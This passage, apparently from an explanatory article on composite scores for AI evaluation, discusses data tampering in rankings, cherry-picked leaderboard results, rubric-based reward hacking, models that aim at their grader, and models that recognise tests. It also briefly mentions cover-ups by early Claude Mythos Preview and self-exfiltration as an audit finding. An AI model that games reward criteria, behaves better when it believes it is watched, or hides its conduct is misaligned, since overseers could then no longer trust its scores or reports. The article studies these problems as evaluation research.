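- **Changing individual data points.** Staff looked for items where there was some "reasonable question" about the right value and where a change would do the "least damage" to other data. They changed three.

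The three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th. The investigators describe Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, as directly involved. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that she rejected the findings about her role. The investigators also wrote that they were not suggesting Chinese officials had acted improperly.

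In the 2020 edition, Jordan was due to top the list of most improved countries. A senior official asked the team to find a way to move Jordan down. When a check found that Jordan's data were correct, the team instead altered Saudi Arabia's data to lift Saudi Arabia past Jordan.

The investigation is good evidence of what happened in two editions, but it can't show how common such changes are in other indexes. It does show that a little tampering can change the order of a ranking when scores are close. Each altered item could also be defended separately, which would make the change hard for an outsider to spot. In the running example, raising one of Model B's ratings from 7 to 8 would tie it with Model C for first place, and most rubrics leave room to argue about one point. An evaluator can reduce the temptation to tamper by settling the ratings and the combination rule before anyone calculates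 the ranking.

### Publishing the best of many tries

AI developers who are allowed to choose which result to publish can improve their ranking without altering any data. This possibility is central to a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a score that adjusts for the strength of each opponent. Voters do not rate separate traits, so the score reflects whatever mixture of qualities they like.

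*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models. It found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model and published a score for only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten over a three-month period. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

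To measure the advantage, they submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Arena's *Our Response* attributes the difference to ordinary noise because the error ranges overlap. That is right, since each score has a standard error of about 11 points and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who publishes the better of two scores is taking advantage of this noise. If 27 equally good versions had errors of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

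The operators estimated a much smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and pointed out that it shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive. They also criticised a simulation that Singh and colleagues used to estimate the benefit of private testing, because the researchers had chosen the spread in scores between versions themselves. That objection is correct, and it makes the simulation poor evidence about the size of the advantage. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, which implies standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points.

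New votes correct for luck, but not for real differences between versions. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The operators see helping developers find their best version as a benefit of the site. That is reasonable if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality and the public gets the version that people voted on. The public did not get the version of Llama 4 that people had voted on. The operators said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the version it tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

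Singh and colleagues also trained models on conversations from the site. Raising the share of these conversations in the training data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. The operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to the site. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without improving much in general.

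The rules have changed since then, though the central practice hasn't. In May 2025, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, adopted a rule that if more than ten versions had been in testing at once, scores would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. In September, it extended this idea to every model that had been tested anonymously, with a "preliminary" tag (LMArena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers who offer a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one on the site, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

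A later edition of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published. Willison also complained that the operators' first reply ignored the cherry-picking. Publishing at least the number of versions tested would let readers estimate how much luck could have contributed to a score.

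### Training against a single reward

Training puts far more pressure on a score than choosing among 27 versions does. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a judge or a learned scoring model rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. One run described below scored 512 answers in each of 300 rounds, more than 150,000 in total.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was the first careful measurement of the effect. The experiment required quality ratings for a huge number of answers, which would have been too expensive to get from people. Researchers at OpenAI instead treated a large scoring model's ratings as the true quality and trained smaller scoring models to imitate them. They then selected or trained for answers that the smaller models rated highly. The large model's ratings of those answers rose at first and then fell, while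 the smaller models' ratings kept rising.

For the simplest method, which generates *n* answers and keeps the top-rated one, a short formula fitted the true score well:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the scoring model. The true score peaks at a distance of α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. The true score fell less under heavy optimization when the scoring model was larger and had more training data. Penalizing movement away from the original model didn't raise the best true score that training could reach.

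### Which rubric criteria models game

The 2022 experiment used one overall rating. Developers now also train models on rubrics with many criteria, and an AI judge marks each one as met or not met. The reward is usually a weighted sum, so experiments with this kind of training directly test what happens to a composite score when a model is trained to increase it.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others. At regular intervals, they had three stronger AI judges recheck the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The table gives the share that all three rejected.

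| Subject | Judge during training | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39% | 65% |
| Science | Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine | Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
| Science | Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

With the weak judge, an increasing share of the apparent progress was false. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with that judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, some false credit remained, but it didn't grow, and the benchmark score was still rising at the end.

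A gap between two judges' scores is better evidence of gaming if it widens during training than if it is just large. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore tracks the gap, grading each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge always scores too high by the same amount, the gap stays constant, so that leniency can't be mistaken for an effect of training.

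The criteria that models exploited fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for instance by accepting an answer that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The proportions barely changed during training or between judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors. Rubric writers could therefore start by splitting criteria that contain an "and".

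A better judge solved only part of the problem. Even then, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to rubrics that mostly check whether something is present, but their evidence is only correlational.

The study also describes a way to tell when to stop training without using stronger judges. It compares the probability the model assigns to its rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in view. If the model has learned to meet the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities should be close. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the stronger judges' scores. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, so a developer watching only that score would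 have had no reason to stop early.

### Whether weights, groups or floors help

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) directly tested changes to the combination rule. Researchers trained a small model on medical questions using a weighted sum of rubric criteria, then measured its coverage and appropriateness on a 100-point scale. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on doctor-written criteria that the training never used, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

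| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the measure that studies usually report and cut the other measure by more than half. Answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

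The researchers could see the incentive before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as rephrasing an answer changed it. A model could therefore drop the key advice, name an extra item and earn a much higher reward. Anyone building a composite score can run this kind of test, which takes far less work than a training run.

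Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If a group has three criteria of equal weight, a sum gives a third of the group's points for each one met, while the new rule gives none until all three are met. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. This works like a floor within the group, but points earned in one group can still make up for points lost in another.

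The researchers compared several other changes, and their results are quite useful to anyone designing a composite:

- Grouping the original criteria, without rewriting them, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.
- Asking the judge for one verdict on the whole checklist recovered nearly 40%.
- Changing the weights didn't prevent the collapse.
- Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so length alone was not to blame.
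- A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

Even the full remedy left appropriateness 17 points below its starting level. The untrained model led partly because it was cautious, since its short answers missed most of the detailed criteria. An AI judge applied the doctors' criteria, so these figures don't establish how patients would fare.

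The damage also depended on the subject. On writing and dialogue tasks, two AI judges that had no rubric both preferred the trained model's answers overall, and on writing they did so almost every time. On science tasks, the judges disagreed completely. A weighted sum therefore doesn't necessarily fail. It did the most harm where one decision, such as whether to call an ambulance, matters more than the rest of the answer.

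*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) supports the idea that the rule for combining scores matters. It describes a method that splits the rubric's score into dimensions and balances them during training, and reports that this reduced gaming on chat, science and medical tasks.

### Models that aim at the grader

The experiments so far show models learning particular tricks. Training might also teach a model the more general skill of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. Such a model would score well on any rubric it could identify, but its scores would be a poor guide to how it behaves when it doesn't expect to be graded.

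It is difficult to test whether a model is trying to please its grader, because graders and users usually want the same things. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader likes a certain style of computer code, and the model starts writing in that style. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might assume that users like the style too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two explanations. They trained each model on invented documents which stated that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed.

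The comparison used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The comparison is well designed because the versions differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they had received. But it covers only one run, which left out the safety training that a released model gets. It shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency to side with the grader, but it doesn't measure how strong that tendency is in the models people use now.

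### Recognising the test

A model can also distort its score by recognising a test and behaving better than usual. With Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make its simulated conversations harder to recognise as tests by writing more realistic scenarios and adding a filter that rejects messages from the auditor that seem implausible and requests new ones. The median drop in how often Claude models said they were in a test was 21.7% with the new scenarios, 37.2% with the filter and 47.3% with both.

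If the models had been behaving well because they recognised the tests, misbehaviour should have become more common as recognition fell. For most of the ten models, it stayed about the same. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it recognises as tests and in 4% of the others. If the share it recognises falls from 40% to 21%, its overall rate of misbehaviour rises only from 3.2% to 3.6%. With 362 conversations, the standard error is about one percentage point, which is too large to detect that rise. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how far the changes reduced silent recognition.

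More recently, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 signs that the model was aware of being evaluated and that it sometimes reasoned about how its answers would be graded. Some of this awareness appeared in the model's internal activity but not in its written reasoning. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with being tested, some kinds of bad behaviour became moderately more common. Suppressing unrelated patterns could also change how much the model talked about tests, which makes the cause harder to identify.

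Anthropic judged the effects on behaviour to be modest but worth watching, which seems fair for this model. A small part of the good conduct in an audit may therefore depend on the model's belief that someone is checking, and a composite of audit ratings would count that part in full.

### A threshold with new wording

A developer can also change what counts as crossing a threshold. Between April and May 2026, Anthropic reworded its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers novel weapons. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

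| Part of the threshold | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" a team | Replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Harder to reach |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with recent PhDs | Unclear |
| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse | Easier to reach |

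Anthropic calls the change "a clarification of the intent" of the earlier threshold and adds that its past arguments for why a model hadn't crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. Even if that is true, the main worry remains that a model could cross the old threshold but not the new one, because it could give a team significant help without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. The new threshold isn't simply more lenient toward developers, since it also lowers the damage requirement, but the change in what the model must be able to do is substantive.

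The rewording probably made no difference for Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued that the model is weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had assessed under the old wording and placed below the threshold. The two exceptions are that Opus 4.8 was slightly better at predicting how RNA sequences would function, and that it got past DNA screening for seven of ten viruses while Mythos Preview got past it for none. Anthropic attributes most of the screening difference to a grading script that wrongly penalised Mythos Preview's approach.

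The wording matters more for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic assessed in September under the new version. The experts found that the model rarely offered new ideas. That is good evidence that it could not replace a world-leading specialist, but much weaker evidence that it could not significantly help a team. Nothing in the published record shows that Anthropic changed the threshold to get a particular result. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by assessing the next few models under both versions, since the verdicts should match if the new wording only clarifies the old.

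## One number, a profile or an overall judgement

A company choosing one of the three models in the running example has to weigh their traits against each other. If it picks Model A over Model C, it has in effect decided that one more point of honesty and four more points of resistance to flattery are worth more than six points of refusal. This is true even if nobody wrote down a weight, including when a committee reads every transcript and then votes.

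A formula at least makes the weights visible, so a colleague who thinks refusal should count for more can object to a particular number. It also always gives the same result for the same ratings, and a developer can settle on it before anyone has seen them.

A formula can be open and consistent and still give bad results, so it matters whether formulas lead to better conclusions than the judgement of well-informed people. Psychologists have been comparing the two for more than seventy years.

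### Formulas against experts

The comparison is between ways of combining information, not ways of collecting it. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), call a method clinical if a person weighs the evidence informally, perhaps after discussing it with others, and mechanical if an equation or other fixed procedure weighs it. A hiring panel uses the clinical method if it talks over an applicant's test scores and interview ratings, and the mechanical method if it adds them up, even though people supplied the ratings.

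The psychologist Paul Meehl made the question prominent with a 1954 book, in which he reviewed twenty studies that tried to predict outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts that he found statistical methods consistently did better than skilled people, and that clinical psychologists reacted with hostility. By 1996, Grove and Meehl could cite 136 studies in which the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one.

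On average, formulas are only modestly more accurate than expert judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate.

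The gap is wider for some decisions about jobs. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcome from much the same information. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Experts |
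|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Squaring the correlations in the first row shows that the formulas accounted for about 19% of the variance in job performance and the experts' judgements for about 8%. These experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and many of them had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a group of 38 students, where the correlation was 0.74 for faculty ratings and 0.54 for the formula.

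Some of that lead arises because many of the formulas were tested on the same people used to fit their weights. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, and under their strictest correction the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it didn't reverse. In the more recent *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a statistical model predicted whether patients would stop injuring themselves with an accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for their therapists. With about 130 patients, that difference is too small to show which was better.

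Experts seem to predict less accurately than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. They give an applicant's past achievements a lot of weight in one case and little in the next. Earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues describe found that a formula built from a judge's own past decisions predicts outcomes better than the judge does. The formula keeps the judge's average weights and discards the variation around them, which is mostly noise. This also helps explain Dawes's finding that even crude weights predict well.

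People have trouble noticing this in themselves. The therapists' confidence had no detectable relation to their accuracy, and according to *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, many practitioners don't think their decisions could be better.

### When there is no outcome to predict

All these studies had outcomes to check the predictions against. Composites of AI traits usually have none, so nobody can show that they are more accurate than an expert's opinion.

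Consistency is still a reason to use a formula, even when there is no outcome to check the scores against. Suppose a reviewer working without a formula weights honesty at 0.5 and refusal at 0.2 on Monday, then swaps the two weights on Friday. Model A scores 7.8 on Monday and 6.0 on Friday, a larger difference than any between the three models under equal weights. A formula would remove that difference, but it wouldn't show which set of weights was right, and a reviewer with bad priorities would now apply them every time.

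Developers can observe some outcomes after release, such as confirmed complaints or successful misuse. A developer could record the reviewers' predictions and the composite for each model before release, then check which came closer to what happened. A dozen releases are far too few to estimate weights from, but Kuncel and colleagues sensibly suggest that, with small samples, several experts set the weights, which are then applied mechanically. The experts still judge what matters and rate the evidence, which they are good at.

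Neither method warrants much confidence in predicting rare disasters. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* quotes a review of 17 statistical models that classified people accurately overall, although "their accuracy of predicting a future suicide event is near zero". A formula can be right about nearly everyone because the event is rare. The same would be true for cover-ups as rare as those by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

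The strongest reason to keep people in charge is that the formula leaves out some important evidence. If an audit finds that a model copied itself to an outside server, its average rating for honesty, flattery and refusal may hardly change, but someone should still be able to stop the release. However, reviewers who can overrule the score whenever they like will make decisions inconsistent again, and in the studies that measured outcomes, departing from the formula helped little or not at all. A developer could list in advance the kinds of findings that override the score and record every override.

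An overall rating from an AI judge, such as Petri's catch-all for concerning behaviour, is also a clinical judgement in Grove and Meehl's sense. It can reflect combinations of behaviour that nobody thought to include in a formula. Research on human judges suggests that an evaluator can estimate the judge's hidden weights by fitting a weighted sum of the narrow ratings to the overall rating across many transcripts. The fitted weights show roughly how much each narrow rating counts towards the overall one, and the leftover variation shows how much the weighted sum fails to explain. Petri 2.0 produces plenty of scores for this, though overlapping dimensions would make some of the individual weights uncertain.

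### Showing the whole profile

A profile lists the score on every dimension and gives no total, so nobody has to choose weights. Readers would see immediately how little Models A and B have in common.

Real models with similar totals also differ a good deal across categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduced BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks in which each question is labelled by subject, skill and whether it depends on a particular culture. The researchers tested 15 open-weights models and selected pairs whose overall accuracy in English was within five percentage points of each other. For each pair, they calculated the average gap between the two models across categories, ignoring which model was ahead.

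| Comparison | Median gap between the two models |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.24 points |
| By subject | 4.70 points |
| By skill | 5.02 points |
| By cultural specificity | 4.49 points |

Some widening is inevitable, since gaps in opposite directions cancel in a total and smaller categories are noisier. But noise can't explain most of it. If the 32,954 English questions were spread evenly over the six subjects, chance alone would produce an average gap of less than one point. The models' ranking also changed between categories, with 29.5% of all pairs swapping places between the science category and the art and sports category. The researchers still regard overall scores as vital for tracking progress, and see profiles as an addition to them.

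A profile's weakness is that readers still have to reach a decision, and they will usually do so by combining the ratings in their heads (the clinical method). Someone who reads 38 ratings for each of 14 models will probably notice a few striking ones and weight them differently from one model to the next. Two readers can then draw opposite conclusions from the same table without discovering that they disagree about weights. It is better to publish the profile with a composite whose weights readers can change, so that they can see both the ratings and the consequences of their own priorities.

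### Ranking only where one system dominates

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Checking for dominance doesn't require weights or equal steps between ratings, because it uses only the order of the two systems on each dimension. The dominant system also can't score lower than the other under a geometric mean or a minimum.

It doesn't settle anything in the running example:

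| Pair | First model is better on | Second model is better on |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Honesty, resistance to flattery | Refusal |
| A and C | Honesty, resistance to flattery | Refusal |
| B and C | Resistance to flattery | Honesty, refusal |

Dominance applies less often as the number of dimensions grows. If the dimensions were unrelated, one of two models would beat the other on every dimension about 25% of the time with three dimensions, 0.4% of the time with nine, and about one time in 137 billion with Petri's 38.

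Real dimensions tend to be related, so one model is more likely to dominate another. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) rated 13 models on nine measures of how well they use financial data tools, then averaged the nine. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, and it dominates Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came second, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came fourth. In the published results, one model dominates the other in 25 of the 78 pairs.

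No model dominates Qwen-3.5-9B, even though it came last overall and was worst on seven of the nine measures. It called very few tools, so it got full marks for avoiding unnecessary steps and duplicate calls. Without those two measures, dominance would settle 56 pairs, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would not be dominated by another model. But leaving out a measure means giving it a weight of zero, and dominance was supposed to avoid the need to choose weights.

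Tiny differences can also prevent a sensible finding of dominance. Sonnet 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on eight of the nine measures and trailed by 0.011 on the other, tool selection accuracy. An evaluator could ignore gaps smaller than the measurement error, provided they set the tolerance before seeing the results. Dominance works best as a first step because it removes options that nobody should choose, whatever their priorities.

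### Varying every choice at once

For the pairs that dominance leaves open, an evaluator can find out how much the ranking depends on the choices behind it. Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola set out a method for composite indicators in 2005. It has four steps:

1. List the choices that a reasonable builder could have made differently, with the alternatives for each.
2. Calculate the composite under many combinations of these alternatives, changing all the choices together.
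3. Record every system's rank each time, and report the range.
4. Work out how much of the variation each choice causes.

The first three steps are called uncertainty analysis and the fourth is sensitivity analysis. In the running example, suppose the evaluator tries three sets of weights for honesty, flattery and refusal (equal, 0.5/0.3/0.2 and 0.2/0.3/0.5). The ratings can be raw or divided by each dimension's standard deviation. The rule can be an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or a minimum, which ignores the weights. These choices give 18 combinations.

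| Model | Versions in which it is first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 0 |

(A and B tie for second in one version, and the table counts both as second.) The table is more informative than the three original composites. It shows that C is never last in the 18 versions, whereas A is usually first or last.

To find out which choice matters most, an evaluator can treat whether C comes first as the result. The correlation ratio again measures the share of the variance that each choice explains by itself. A choice's total effect is the share that would remain, on average, if the evaluator fixed all the other choices and varied only that one. It therefore also includes the choice's effects in combination with the others.

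| Choice | By itself | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 32.5% | 60% |
| Normalisation | 5% | 45% |
| Combination rule | 2.5% | 60% |

Changing the combination rule often changes the winner, but the rule seems to hardly matter when its effects are averaged over everything else, because they cancel out. On raw ratings, using the minimum moves first place from C to B, while on standardised ratings it puts C first. The total effects add up to more than 100% because they include shared effects several times.

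The method's reliability depends on the list of alternatives. Taking the minimum of standardised ratings is hard to defend, because honesty's small standard deviation makes its standardised ratings so large that honesty is never the lowest. Without those three versions, C comes first in 7 of 15, and its lead looks less secure. The list should be public, because a builder could leave out an inconvenient alternative to make the ranking look stable.

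Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, ran a simpler check of this kind for an AI trait. Their composite measures how far a model shifts between reporting expert opinion and giving its own view when a user asks for one or the other. They re-ranked eight models under nine alternative rules. Under every rule that still combined several measures, the same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom, but the order within the top three depended on the weights, so Liu and Ren decline to name a winner.

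Liu and Ren also conclude that normalisation doesn't drive their ranking, after dividing one of the measures by its highest value (0.210) instead of its 95th percentile (0.199). Those values are so close that this was a mild test. Min-max normalisation of the same measure, a harsher test, would leave the top four and the bottom two in place but increase the leader's margin over second place from about 0.02 to about 0.22. Liu and Ren also mostly varied their choices one at a time, which can miss combined effects like those in the running example.

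### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

An evaluator who uses an AI judge must also choose whether the judge scores each criterion in a separate request or reads the whole rubric and scores everything at once. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran three inexpensive judges both ways in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts per method on nine sets of material with human ratings, including chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and dialogues.

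Neither method was more accurate overall. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), 16 showed that the two methods were within five percentage points of each other, 7 were inconclusive and 4 showed a clear difference. Reading the whole rubric raised two judges' accuracy on the essays by about 6 points each. It lowered one judge's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to general questions and another's by 4.5 points on an assistant's replies. The essay gains are the best supported of the four differences because they remain significant on the main test after correcting for the 27 comparisons. Even so, the better of those two judges matched human essay ratings only about 36% of the time.

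Methods with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. The table compares the verdicts that changed between methods with those that changed when the same judge repeated its whole-rubric scoring on about a tenth of the material.

| Judge | Changed between methods | Changed on a repeat | Cost of separate requests, relative to whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.8 times |
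| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.2 times |

Switching methods partway through a comparison could therefore look like a change in the models. Using separate requests took 4.9 times as many requests, but the cost rose by much less than that.

Separate requests can also reduce halo, as they did in Sunkavalli's audit, and this can make a composite more accurate even if the single ratings are not. Suppose 38 ratings each have an error of one point. If the correlation between the errors falls from 0.31 to 0.16, as it did in the audit, the error in their average falls from 0.57 to 0.43 points. Separate requests are worth the money if the evaluator wants to publish a composite or study how the traits are related. For a quick check of one criterion, there is little reason to prefer either separate or combined requests.

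This experiment doesn't test overall judgement against a formula, because the judges gave a separate verdict on every criterion under both methods. Its results are still a reason for caution about relying on several judges, because the judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven sets with graded ratings. When they read the whole rubric, the middle of their three verdicts was less accurate on every set than the best single judge's verdict.

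### What a published composite should disclose

Readers can't repeat most of these checks unless the builder publishes what they need. Each item in the table would expose a particular error.

| What to publish | The error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Every system's rating on every dimension | A good total that hides one very low rating, such as Model A's 3 |
| The rubric's description of each level | Adding steps of unequal size as if they were equal |
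| Whether more of each trait is always better | Rewarding a tendency beyond the point where it helps |
| The normalisation formula | A change of scale that alters gaps or ranks |
| Each dimension's weight, actual influence and direction | A heavily weighted dimension that has no effect, or one that counts twice |
| The combination rule and any floors | Strength in one trait making up for a dangerous weakness in another |
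| The mix of scenarios and the number of conversations | A change in the test that looks like a change in the model |
| The judge's version, instructions and agreement with people | Bias, or a new judge's severity, that looks like a difference between models |
| Measurement error and the range of ranks | A lead that comes from noise or from one debatable choice |
| The worst conversations and the number of severe failures | Rare, serious misconduct that disappears in an average |
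| The number of versions tested, and which one users get | The luckiest of many attempts, or a version made for the test |
| Each cut-off, when the builder set it and any later rewording | A line that moved after the results came in |

*FinTrace* discloses enough for readers to check its scoring. Cao and colleagues say that they rescaled their ratings of 1 to 5 to run from 0 to 1, but the published ratings show that the totals match division by five, which turns the worst possible rating into 0.2. Starting the scale at zero would lower Qwen-3.5-9B's total from 0.412 to 0.290 but wouldn't change the ranking. The paper also discloses that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came second, judged six of the nine measures. Three of the other top four models had written the reference solutions, which financial experts then reviewed. None of this proves that the ranking is biased, but sceptics can use it to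 decide what to test, for example by repeating the scoring with a judge from another company.

Liu and Ren acknowledge that they had no human labels to check their two AI judges against, that they didn't record how often the judges disagreed, and that one measure's scale depends on which models are compared. They also warn that a higher score isn't always better, since a medical system that volunteers strong opinions about drug interactions is worse than one that reports the evidence.

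If an evaluator discloses every scenario, developers can train on them. The evaluator can instead publish the rubric, the weights and a sample of scenarios, keep the other scenarios private, and let an independent auditor inspect them. Whether to publish the weights is a harder question. Developers can use published weights to see which points are easiest to gain, but if the weights are secret, nobody else can check or dispute the priorities behind the score, and being able to do so was the main reason to prefer a formula.
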